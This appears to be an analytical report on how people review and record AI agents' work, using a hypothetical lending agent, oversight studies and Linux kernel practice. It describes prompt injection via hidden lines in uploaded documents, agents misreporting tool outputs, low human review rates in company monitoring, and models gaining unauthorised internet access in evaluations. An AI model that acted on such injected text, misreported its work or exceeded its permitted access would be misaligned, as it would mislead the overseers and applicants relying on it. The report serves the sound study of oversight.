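A lender that rewards its supplier for a low referral rate may get an agent that refers fewer cases without being right more often. Applicants may also try to influence which cases are referred. For example, a loan applicant could hide a line describing the case as routine in an uploaded document. AWS advises against relying on a language model to classify a request's risk if the model has read the untrusted material the request is based on, because someone could write that material to make the request look harmless.

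AWS's guidance recommends letting fixed rules decide which cases a person reviews. A model's opinion is optional, and the rules check it again. The lender could have a rule that sends a case to a person whenever the agent left an uploaded file unopened, which would have caught the workshop's case. The agent could then add cases for review but never remove them.

### The goal, the plan, the steps and the output

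Even a lender that reviews all 400 cases must choose which part of the agent's work to check. Most lenders review only the final output, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that this can't reliably catch agents' errors. The main reason is that each step builds on the one before. Once the workshop's agent had the wrong repayment, every later step was consistent with the mistake.

Agents also make mistakes when they use tools. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that invent tools, give real tools the wrong inputs, or misreport what a tool returned. The summary "credit register: no defaults" looks the same whether the register listed no defaults or the agent misreported it. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) therefore say in *Agent-Native Applications* that people need to govern the intermediate steps as well, such as the agent's tool calls, data access and delegation to other agents.

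The table applies this to the workshop. The wording of the goal and the plan is invented.

| Part reviewed | What a reviewer could notice | What she would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: "Decline businesses that are not yet established" | "Established" could mean years of trading or years at one address | How the agent will interpret it |
| Plan: read the form and bank statements, calculate coverage, compare, recommend | No step looks for evidence about the premises | Whether the agent will follow the plan |
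| Intermediate actions | The agent never opened "scan_0147", and recorded $2,100 where the statement has $1,200 | Whether accurate steps lead to a sensible recommendation |
| Final output | Eight months at one address is poor evidence of inexperience | What the agent left out |

The goal and the plan take the least time to review, because the lender uses much the same ones for all 400 files. An hour spent on the word "established" could prevent the same mistake in dozens of cases. But an agent doesn't always do what it planned. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A person or a simple program therefore has to compare the plan with the trace afterwards.

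Reviewing every intermediate action is rarely practical. Luo and Leon-Garcia's design instead has checkpoints where the software pauses until a person gives permission, clarification or other input. These are much like the control points in the FRC's guidance for auditors.

Reviewers can also gradually stop checking the steps without anyone deciding that they should. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August risk report, describes how people who give agents longer tasks start checking progress scores, test results and model-written summaries instead. In one case it describes, the dashboard was green and nobody opened the notebook for three days.

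### Before or after the effect

Reviewing an agent's action after it has taken effect can still help if the organisation can undo it. The lender can reopen the bakery's application a week after declining it, although by then the owner may have borrowed elsewhere on worse terms. The lender can't easily recover $75,000 that a borrower has already spent. A message that reads "Payment released. Approve?" is only a notification, because the payment stands whatever the reviewer answers. Actions that nobody can reverse need something that blocks them in advance. In an April 2026 risk assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic likewise calls monitoring after the fact "an unsuitable mitigation" for such actions.

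"Before" also needs a reference point. Suppose the agent, while still gathering facts about the workshop, emails the landlord to ask whether the tenant is leaving. A person reviews the recommendation the next day, before the lender decides anything. If the owner had been negotiating quietly to stay, that review comes too late to prevent the harm the email caused. A lender that promises review before a decision takes effect should therefore list the actions that can't be undone, including those the agent takes partway through its work, and require approval before each one.

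An agent may keep running for some time even when people respond quickly. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run ended two and a half hours after that. For a review meant to prevent harm, the relevant time runs from the agent's action until someone stops the agent or repairs the damage, not just until a person starts reviewing.

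### Batches, timeouts and standing approvals

Some common arrangements record approval for cases that nobody has examined. In batch approval, for example, one click covers many items. A manager who checks that 300 loan approvals add up to less than the month's lending budget has reviewed the total, and that may be all the lender needs from her. But she hasn't reviewed any of the individual loans, so the lender can't count them as reviewed.

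Under approval by timeout, a recommendation takes effect unless somebody objects within a set period, such as 48 hours. If reviewers get through 250 of the 400 files in that time, the recommendations in the other 150 take effect unread. More take effect unread when reviewers are ill, on holiday or busy with a difficult case. If the log records only "approved", nobody can tell later which recommendations were reviewed.

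AWS recommends the opposite default. When nobody responds in time, the software should try a second reviewer or a manager, or fall back on something safe, usually blocking the action. But AWS also warns against processes that stall indefinitely because a reviewer is away, and the bakery's owner may need an answer before her builder's bill falls due. If an action is small and easy to reverse, letting it proceed after a timeout may be sensible, provided the lender records the timeout as "no response".

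A standing approval lets a person approve a type of action once, so that similar actions can go ahead without her. For instance, a credit officer might approve all renewals under $5,000 for customers who have never missed a payment. She reviews the rule but not the individual renewals. AWS accepts this for routine operations if each approval is narrow, open to audit and easy to revoke. It also requires that riskier operations either be excluded or be reconfirmed at set intervals. It rejects approvals that cover every future operation of a given type, because these remove human oversight from all of them.

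### How much agent activity people read at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies run so many agents that their staff can read very little of what the agents do. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, about 30,000 agents do research and engineering work inside Anthropic at any one time. The company uses 6% to 12% of its computing resources for safety monitoring, depending on the task, so software reads far more of their work than people do.

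Pistillo and colleagues collected figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic. From OpenAI's March 2026 account of how it monitors its internal coding agents, they infer that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the agents' runs went to people for review. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. Software filters and summarises these, and people then read about 50. These figures imply a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read about one in every one to two million of all transcripts and one in 2,000 of those flagged.

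Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI reports monitoring "most" of the settings in which its models work. Both companies' figures measure monitoring for harmful or unwanted behaviour by agents, which is separate from checking the quality of the agents' work.

Pistillo and colleagues' summary, that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity, is therefore too broad. In its April assessment, Anthropic reported that people review some research code, and the large majority of the nontrivial code used directly in developing models or running infrastructure, before it enters the company's shared codebases. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company, which suggests that people do a great deal of it. The count of 50 transcripts excludes these reviews. The reviews may not always be deep, though. Pistillo and colleagues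 quote an admission in an Anthropic document that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

Monitoring can be good even when people read only a small share of transcripts. Suppose 30 of a week's 75 million transcripts show serious misbehaviour. A reviewer who reads 50 at random has about a one in 50,000 chance of seeing any of the 30, and reading 5,000 would raise that only to about one in 500. But if good filters put 24 of the 30 among the 50 she reads, and she recognises three-quarters of those, she catches 18, or 60% of the serious cases, by reading fewer than one transcript in a million.

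The share of flaws caught at each stage matters far more than the share of items that people read, but little public evidence exists on how many are caught. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. The report proposes planting known flaws to measure what monitors and people miss.

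A random sample would help estimate how many serious cases are among the roughly 99,950 flagged transcripts that nobody reads each week, but it would have to be large. If people read 50 of these and found nothing serious, the rate of serious cases could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three, or about 6,000 cases. They would have to read 3,000 and find nothing serious to lower that limit to about 100 cases.

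The small number of readers also leaves little spare capacity for emergencies. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which would take people 100 weeks to read at 50 a week. The company could presumably speed up, but the researchers doubt that would be enough in a severe incident.

The scope of a search also affects how many incidents a company can report. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers four cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the open internet. One dated from January, but the company didn't find it until August. Anthropic had also reported three incidents from a review of 141,006 runs. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in a letter which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm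 that there were no other incidents. Without those answers, nobody outside the company could tell whether there had been other incidents beyond the runs it reviewed.

Anthropic has since signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR may read transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred, so it can look for cases in places the incidents would not have led it to.

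## Recording who judged what

Once an organisation has decided which cases and steps people review, it needs a record of what those people did. The hypothetical lender's software adds one line to the file after each decision, such as "Reviewed and approved: M. Webb, October 14, 10:42". Like the log entry for the bakery's decline, this line doesn't show how deeply Webb reviewed the case. It also doesn't show whether she agreed with the agent's reasons, accepted the outcome for reasons of her own, or had no view.

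Timestamps, like review times, can sometimes rule out a real review but can't prove that one took place. If 300 approvals carry Webb's name and the time 10:42, she can't have read all 300 files.

### Five roles behind one signature

Webb's line also combines roles that different people may hold. The table lists them separately for the bicycle workshop's loan. The agent recommended declining that loan because it misread a repayment and mistook eight months at one address for a short trading history. The names and version number are invented.

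| Role | What the record should identify | The workshop's loan |
|---|---|---|
| Task-setter | Who wrote the agent's goal, and the wording in force at the time | K. Brandt, credit policy manager, who wrote "Decline businesses that are not yet established" |
| Agent | The system, its version and its tools | Lending agent, version 3.2, with access to the credit register |
| Reviewer | Who examined the recommendation | M. Webb, loan officer |
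| Approver | Who let the decision take effect | L. Ferris, senior loan officer |
| Accountable person | Who answers to the applicant and the regulator | The head of lending |

At a small lender, one person may hold several of these roles, which is fine if the record shows it. Recording the roles separately helps because mistakes in different roles need different remedies. If the word "established" led the agent to treat a new address as inexperience, Brandt has to rewrite the goal, and more training for Webb would not help. If the misreading began with version 3.2, the lender needs the version number to find the other loans affected. If the record names only Webb, the lender will probably not look for causes elsewhere.

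### When each person relies on the other

A second signature adds little if the two people haven't agreed who checks what. Suppose both Webb and Ferris must sign every decline. Webb reads only the agent's summary because she expects Ferris to check the file. Ferris sees that Webb has reviewed the case and signs too, so the record names two reviewers even though neither opened the bank statements.

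If two reviewers each catch 75% of errors when working carefully, and they miss errors independently, together they catch 1 − 0.25 × 0.25, or about 94%. If each is less careful because the other is also checking, and catches only 40%, together they catch 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%, which is less than the 75% one careful reviewer would catch. The real figure would probably be lower still, because two people who read the same summary tend to miss the same things.

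Something similar seems to have happened in the Linux kernel, whose developers review one another's changes, or "patches", before merging them. According to a Tom's Hardware article reposted on SoylentNews, the maintainer Sasha Levin submitted a patch that an AI model had written entirely, including its description, without disclosing this. Other developers reviewed and tested the patch but didn't notice that it made the kernel slower in some respect. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, acknowledged that the review had been inadequate, partly because the patch carried no label. Reviewers who see an experienced developer's name on a patch can easily assume that the developer has thought through every line.

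The lender can reduce this risk by recording who did what. Webb might record that she compared the figures with the bank statements, and Ferris might record that he checked the decline against the criteria and relied on Webb for the figures. If neither entry mentions the landlord's letter, Ferris can see before he signs that nobody has read it.

### A weak entry and an adequate one

A weak entry for the workshop reads: "Reviewed. Agree with decline. M. Webb, October 14, 10:42." An adequate entry for the same decision might look like this:

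| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item as it stood | Application 2291; recommendation of October 14, 9:05, by agent version 3.2; copy attached |
| Material opened | Application form; bank statements for July to September; company registration; "scan_0147" |
| Depth | Level 4, working from the lending criteria; read the recommendation first |
| Not reviewed | Credit register search; bank statements before July |
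| Reasons | "Old loan costs her $1,200 a month, not $2,100. Coverage is 1.33, passes. Nine years' trading, passes. Landlord wants her out in four months and there's no new lease on file. Decline on premises only." |
| Changes | Outcome unchanged; both of the agent's reasons removed from the letter, premises added |
| AI help in the review | A program listed the files the agent had not opened; none in writing the reasons |
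| Reviewer | M. Webb, 35 minutes, finished 10:42 |
| Approver | L. Ferris, 11:20; read this entry and "scan_0147", relied on Webb for the figures |

Both entries record a decline, so counting only changed outcomes would not distinguish them. Only the longer entry shows that Webb found two errors and kept them out of the letter to the owner.

The copy of the recommendation matters because the agent may run again. If the owner uploads a new lease on October 15 and the agent produces another recommendation, Webb's approval shouldn't carry over to a version she never saw. The lender can't rely on recreating the old version later, because the same model can give different answers to the same input.

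The field for parts not reviewed shows the next person where to look. Staff should write "none" if they reviewed everything, because a blank could also mean they forgot to fill it in. The reasons are most convincing when they include something missing from the agent's summary, such as the $1,200 and the landlord's notice.

The record needs a separate field for AI help in the review, because such help can reduce the review's depth without anyone noticing. If Webb had asked a second model to summarise the bank statements, she would have compared one model's reading with another's. Such help is becoming common. Kernel developers now run several leading AI models over each patch to filter out invented findings, according to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026).

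Webb reports most of the entry's contents herself, and she could fill it in without doing the work. Software can check part of it by logging which files she opened, though she could open a file without reading it.

### What auditors have to record

Auditors have kept records of this kind for decades. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025) requires them to record who performed the work and when they completed it, and who reviewed it, with "the date and extent of such review". The standard's guidance says this means documenting what work was reviewed, who reviewed it and when. "Extent" here is what this report calls scope, and an auditor can comply without recording how closely the reviewer looked. The version of the PCAOB's *AS 1215* that takes effect on December 15, 2026 requires the reviewer's name and the date of the review but doesn't mention its extent.

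The two standards give more useful guidance on how much detail is enough. Under both, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what the team did, found and concluded. The lender could apply this test by giving Webb's entry to a loan officer from another branch and asking him to explain the decline to the workshop's owner, which he couldn't do from the weak entry.

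Both standards also preserve inconvenient information. Under the PCAOB's rules, the file must include evidence that contradicts the final conclusion on a significant matter, and a team member who disagrees with the conclusion should document the disagreement. Nobody may delete anything once the file is complete, and any later addition needs a date, a name and a reason. Amendments adopted in 2024 cut the time for completing the file from 45 days to 14, partly to reduce the opportunity for improper changes, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on General Responsibilities of the Auditor* (2024).

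According to the FRC's standard, notes written after the work are likely to be less accurate than notes written at the time, and a spoken explanation isn't adequate support on its own. So if Webb reconstructed her reasons a year later, when the owner complains, they would be poor evidence of what she thought in October.

Some of this recording needs no effort from the reviewer. At the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, software automatically logs who reviews which documents and when, according to the office's *Documenting evidence of the extent of review* (2018). A reviewer who wants something changed writes a review note, and the person who prepared the document must respond to it.

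### Sign-offs and tags in the Linux kernel

Kernel developers record their part in a patch with short tags that stay in the project's history. In *RFC*, Corbet (2007) proposed a definition of "Reviewed-by" and pointed out that developers had begun adding the tag before they had discussed what it meant. In *Re* (2007), a reply in the same discussion, a developer explained that "Acked-by" generally meant that the person had no objection to the idea and may have read only the patch's description.

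Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*, a person who offers a "Reviewed-by" tag states that they carried out a technical review, raised any concerns with the patch's author and were satisfied with the response. They also state that they consider the patch worthwhile and know of no issue that should keep it out, but they expressly don't guarantee that it works. A "Tested-by" tag means that the named person tested the patch successfully in some environment. If the patch later changes substantially, its author should remove both tags.

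A lender could copy this arrangement by writing one statement of what a reviewer claims and disclaims by marking a case "reviewed". Webb could then use that one word and spend her time on the details of the case.

The "Signed-off-by" tag, by contrast, certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this tag, because only humans can legally make the certification. The human who submits the patch must review all AI-generated code, ensure that it meets the licensing rules, and take full responsibility for it. The tag doesn't show how thorough that review was.

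The project had less success with recording AI involvement. In early 2026 it began asking contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag with the AI tool's name and the model version. Corbet (2026), in *Re*, recalled that the tag was meant to help developers find the patches a model had helped to write if a copyright ruling went against the model or it proved prone to a certain kind of security flaw. He couldn't predict whether the tag would prove useful for either purpose.

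In July, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed shortening the tag to "LLM" and mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before applying patches. Jeff Layton objected that it was unclear why the project wanted the information at all. His separate proposal to abolish the tag appears in Pinchart (2026), in *Re*.

The Linux kernel maintainers agreed in October to drop the requirement that contributors tag changes made with AI, and it was gone from the kernel documentation by early November. In the latest development cycle, only 1,884 of 18,533 changes (about 10%) carried the tag, while one maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors used AI, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Reviewers could infer almost nothing from a missing tag, because some contributors hadn't read the rule and others feared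 a backlash.

A developer quoted in Brauner (2026), in *Re*, suggested recording how far people relied on AI instead of which model they used. His sample tags ranged from translating a patch's description to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Such tags would help a reviewer far more than a version number, but few people would admit to not understanding their own patch.

The lender's record has the same two problems. Staff will neglect a field that nobody uses, and if a manager reprimands Webb for admitting that she skipped the credit register search, staff will write "none" the next time they skip a check.

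### Words that match the work

Research authors have a similar problem with disclosure. Xexéo considers the statement that AI was used to prepare a manuscript "often true but weak", because it omits what the AI did and whether anyone checked the result. His scheme therefore records generation separately from evaluation. An author may have fully reviewed a paragraph that an AI system wrote, and a paragraph the author wrote may have gone unchecked. An "AI-assisted" label on a loan file likewise gives no information about Webb's review.

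Records can also use more exact words for how a claim was checked. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, propose a method for checking AI-generated research in which each such word or phrase requires a certain kind of evidence. "Proved" requires a general proof or an exact certificate, "checked on examples" means someone tried particular cases, and "numerically supported" means the evidence is approximate computation.

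One demonstration applied part of the method to the claim that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x of zero or more, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the system tested two readings. It refuted the claim that the maximum is exactly 0.37 and proved that it rounds to 0.37. A person still had to decide which reading the claim's author had meant. The demonstration covered only two small claims, so it doesn't show how well the method works in general.

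Eigner and colleagues would also report which decisions came from the human and which from the AI, including where each corrected the other. They refuse to give an overall "AI share" because a conceptual correction and thousands of lines of code can't be measured in the same unit. A lender that described a decision as "80% human" would have the same problem.

For loans, staff might write "figures checked" for a level 3 review, "reasons judged" for level 4 and "decided independently" for level 5, provided they recorded their own view first. The workshop's entry qualifies for "reasons judged", but anyone summarizing it should add that Webb didn't check the credit register search.

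Even a precisely worded label can stay in use after the checking it describes has stopped. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied a first-year economics course at a UK university where a tutor checked AI-generated podcasts, question lists and study guides against the course documents. Students received these materials labelled "AI-generated and academically verified", with the tutor's name. Several of the 36 students who gave interviews or feedback placed their trust in the tutor, whom they knew. Some reported that the label made them more willing to engage with the materials, though they still examined them critically.

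Weaker students' marks held up better in the half of the course with these materials than in the half without them. The study can't separate the effect of checking from the effect of having extra materials, so it's better evidence about how students understood the label than about whether checking raised marks.

Dang and Nguyen warn that such a label can keep reassuring people after the checking has become cursory. They recommend naming the verifier and logging the checking time and the changes made for each item. The tutor estimated that producing and checking a week's materials took about 30 minutes. If that fell to five minutes for the same amount of material, the log would give the course team a reason to ask why.

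### Blame without control

Naming a reviewer can also be unfair to her. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), argues that people often blame the human nearest to an automated system for failures they could do little to prevent. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

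One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it, so the operators couldn't tell from the light whether the valve had closed. Early accounts still stressed the operators' mistakes.

Webb could end up in a similar position. If she must review all 400 recommendations in a 35-hour week, she has five and a quarter minutes for each, about a third of the time the account reader needed to check facts. When a bad decline leads to a complaint, the lender can produce her signature, but the file doesn't name the manager who set her workload.

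Without a named person, nobody answers for a decision. "The system recommended it" and "the team approved it" give the workshop's owner no one to question, and an agent can't lose its job or pay compensation. But this justifies naming someone only if they could have acted differently. A kernel developer can hold back a patch until she understands it, so it's fair to make her take full responsibility for it, but a loan officer with a quota of 400 can't hold back decisions in the same way.

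It is therefore fair to name a reviewer only if she has enough time for the promised depth of review, access to the sources and to information about the agent's known weaknesses, and authority to refuse to sign without penalty. The lender should be able to show each of these from its own records, by comparing the caseload with the time the work takes and by keeping any objections that staff raised. If Webb lacked one of them, the record should name whoever chose not to provide it. Even a well-supported reviewer doesn't control how the agent works, so the record should still name the task-setter and the accountable person as well.

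### The costs of detailed records

At five minutes each, 400 full entries a week would take 33 hours, nearly a full-time job, while entries for just the 100 declines would take a little over eight. The FRC's standard states that recording every matter an auditor considers is "neither necessary nor practicable". The lender could reserve full entries for declines, changed recommendations and large loans, and record only the version, the depth and the names for routine approvals.

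Managers could also use logs of opened files and minutes spent to monitor staff, for example by ranking reviewers by speed. Reviewers might then hurry, or leave documents open to look diligent, and either would make the log less reliable as evidence of review. It would be safer to look at times by type of case, and at one person's times only when there is a specific concern.

Staff who expect a lawyer to read their entries may also write defensively. They may use phrases like "considered all relevant factors", which are hard to attack because they contain nothing anyone can check. A reviewer may also leave out her doubts, such as one about the landlord's letter, even though the approver needs to see them. The auditors' rule on recording disagreement helps only if managers treat recording doubts as part of the job.

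The worst outcome is a record in which the agent writes the reviewer's reasons. If the software offers Webb a paragraph beginning "Having examined the applicant's accounts, I conclude", she can accept it with a click. The entry would look much better than the weak one but show no more about what she did, and nobody could check it against what she was thinking. Kernel developers also use AI to write and edit patch descriptions, according to Hackaday, but a reader can compare those with the code. The software can safely correct Webb's spelling, but she should write her reasons before it offers any text, and the record should mark any text she later accepts.

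## Whether reviewers reach the depth expected of them

Webb's entry on the bicycle workshop shows which files she opened and why she declined the loan, but not which errors she overlooked, because people don't write down errors they haven't noticed. To measure how often reviewers miss errors, someone has to give them items with known errors and count how many they catch. Researchers have run such tests on office workers, doctors and radiologists, who often missed errors even with the evidence in front of them.

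### Checking an agent's steps

The three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* are the experiments most like the lender's situation. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company and used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and shows its steps as text and screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. The tasks were to put a pizza in an online cart, list a recipe site's tuna appetisers, and work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participant and agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine runs, the recipes in five of ten and the aquarium in ten of twelve. These figures exclude runs that failed for technical reasons or timed out. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an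 estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer.

The failed pizza order shows the difference between levels 2 and 3 on the six-level scale. The participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart, and believed it. The log was clear, but only the browser showed that the cart held two.

In the second study, participants looked at finished runs and decided whether the agent's answer was right. They saw each run through one of three displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with clickable citations, or a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

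Several participants who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this impression because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not how badly the agent carried out one of them. At the lender, "read the bank statements, calculate coverage, compare with the criteria" is a sensible sequence even when the agent reads $1,200 as $2,100.

For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the agent's ordinary display and linked each item to the relevant step. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with each display. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants made 35 correct judgments out of 48 (72.9%) with the ordinary display and 37 out of 48 (77.1%) with the new one. When they caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary one. But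 when they missed an error, their average confidence in their judgment was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgments with the new display both came from sound answers, since participants rejected two of these with the ordinary display and none with the new one. So the new display made people faster and more confident but did not help them catch more errors.

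With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. The false confidence probably arose because the new display put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met it, whether or not that was true.

### Professionals given wrong advice

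*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. The researchers gave one group the unaltered recommendations and the other group a version with errors planted in three of the six.

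Graders who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to gave the first group an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The first group's top-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. If the whole adjusted gap arose in the three altered cases, it averaged 28 points across those cases. It was presumably larger among doctors who read the bad advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

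The trial can't separate the effect of getting bad advice from the effect of missing good advice, because no group worked without AI. In the three altered cases, the second group received bad advice while the first group received good advice. Another experiment suggests that bad advice does harm by itself. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, 223 healthcare professionals made simulated diagnoses, and wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy to significantly below baseline.

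The most dramatic figures come from an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time and the most experienced 82.3%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%.

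Every radiologist had the mammogram available throughout, so they all had the evidence needed to disagree. The lender should therefore not assume its reviewers will catch a misread repayment just because the bank statement is open beside the recommendation.

### Warnings and judging first

Reviewers did better in one study when they also saw information about the AI's accuracy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers again planted errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average of ratings from three AI models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations,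 with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

The trial didn't test the two aids separately, but the case-by-case warnings probably helped more, since a doctor can't tell from a benchmark figure which three cases to doubt. Such warnings depend on the other models detecting the error, and they may detect a mistake that a researcher has inserted more easily than one that several models would naturally make.

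A second remedy is to have people judge a case before they see the AI's view, as at level 5. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 US doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Forty-three doctors diagnosed each case with their usual resources, then saw the AI's analysis and a comparison with their own, and could revise their answers. The other 27 saw the AI's analysis first. The judge-first group scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% after revising, while the AI-first group scored 85%.

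The difference between 82% and 85% was not statistically significant, and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9%. This seems to count against judging first, though the trial offers little evidence on cases where the AI is wrong, which is when judging first should help most. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI working alone scored higher than the doctors did without it, so following it was usually a good idea.

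In the trial's judge-first group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the AI's analysis, and fell in 12. The doctors' views also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of judge-first cases, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. If Webb records her view of a loan before she sees the recommendation, the lender should keep her notes away from the agent until it has finished.

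Some evidence from real consultations is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assistance. A classifier could tell the notes apart barely better than chance, and there were no significant differences in areas such as diagnosis and treatment plans. These doctors don't seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But doctors who paid it little attention would have produced the same result, so the comparison doesn't show that they caught its mistakes.

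### What software developers report

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers used agents at least weekly, most of them daily. They oversaw an agent by setting limits before it started, planning with it, watching it work and reviewing what it produced. They found agent-written code hard to review, and one shortcut was to treat test results as a guarantee that the code was correct, although code can pass its tests and still be broken. The researchers conclude that developers opt for "efficient, not perfect" oversight.

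Reviewers in a larger survey say they are stricter with AI-written code. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about code changes written mainly by people and mainly by AI. About 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change and 19.4% a human-written one. They also gave test coverage less weight for AI-written changes, and 55.2% counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for these changes, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones.

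The interview and survey findings may differ because the interviewed developers were directing agents themselves, whereas the survey asked about approving submitted changes. The survey also records what people say they do. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. A lender that asked its reviewers how carefully they review the agent's work might get sincere answers that don't match their decisions.

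### Why reviews become shallow

Shallow review has at least six plausible causes, but the experiments clearly support only two: the amount of material in each item and the influence of the recommendation.

Participants in all three user studies complained about the amount they had to read, and some checked the arithmetic but missed errors elsewhere. Each person judged only a few runs, so the studies don't show how well someone reviews the 300th file of the week. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) hypothesizes that at high volume people catch more errors by auditing a sample than by approving every action, and proposes a way to test this.

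Rare errors probably make reviewers less alert, but the experiments with AI advice couldn't show this because they included so many errors. Half the answers in the third user study were wrong, as were half the recommendations in the altered group of the Pakistani trial. At a 5% error rate, the lender's reviewers would see 19 sound recommendations for every faulty one. The evidence on rare errors comes from older research on automation. Ghanem cites work by Parasuraman and Manzey in which experts became less vigilant when a system was reliably right and became vigilant again when its reliability varied.

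Fluent writing may be another reason reviewers miss errors. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, confident language could plausibly make people accept more wrong advice, but the studies identified for that review didn't test this directly. A direct test would present the same wrong recommendation in both polished and clumsy prose. The user studies provide evidence for a related cause, people's trust in steps that sound sensible. Explanations don't reliably help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites recent data in which they sometimes increased trust in incorrect recommendations.

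The recommendation can also pull a reviewer's judgment towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. The radiologists' results fit this explanation very well, but they also fit deference. The suggestion may have changed how a radiologist saw the image, or she may have privately kept her own view and deferred because she thought the AI knew better. Recording her view before she saw the suggestion would protect it from anchoring, but it would do less to prevent deference, because she could still give way afterwards.

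Asking reviewers whether the recommendation swayed them is unlikely to show whether it did. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, anchored on the prices as heavily as students did, but most denied it.

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to disagree. Ghanem traces the argument to Bainbridge, who observed four decades ago that more reliable automation gives people fewer chances to practise for the occasions when they must take over. The radiologists' results suggest that skill offers some protection, since the most experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. They don't show that working with AI erodes skill. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to test the same reviewers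 without assistance over months or years.

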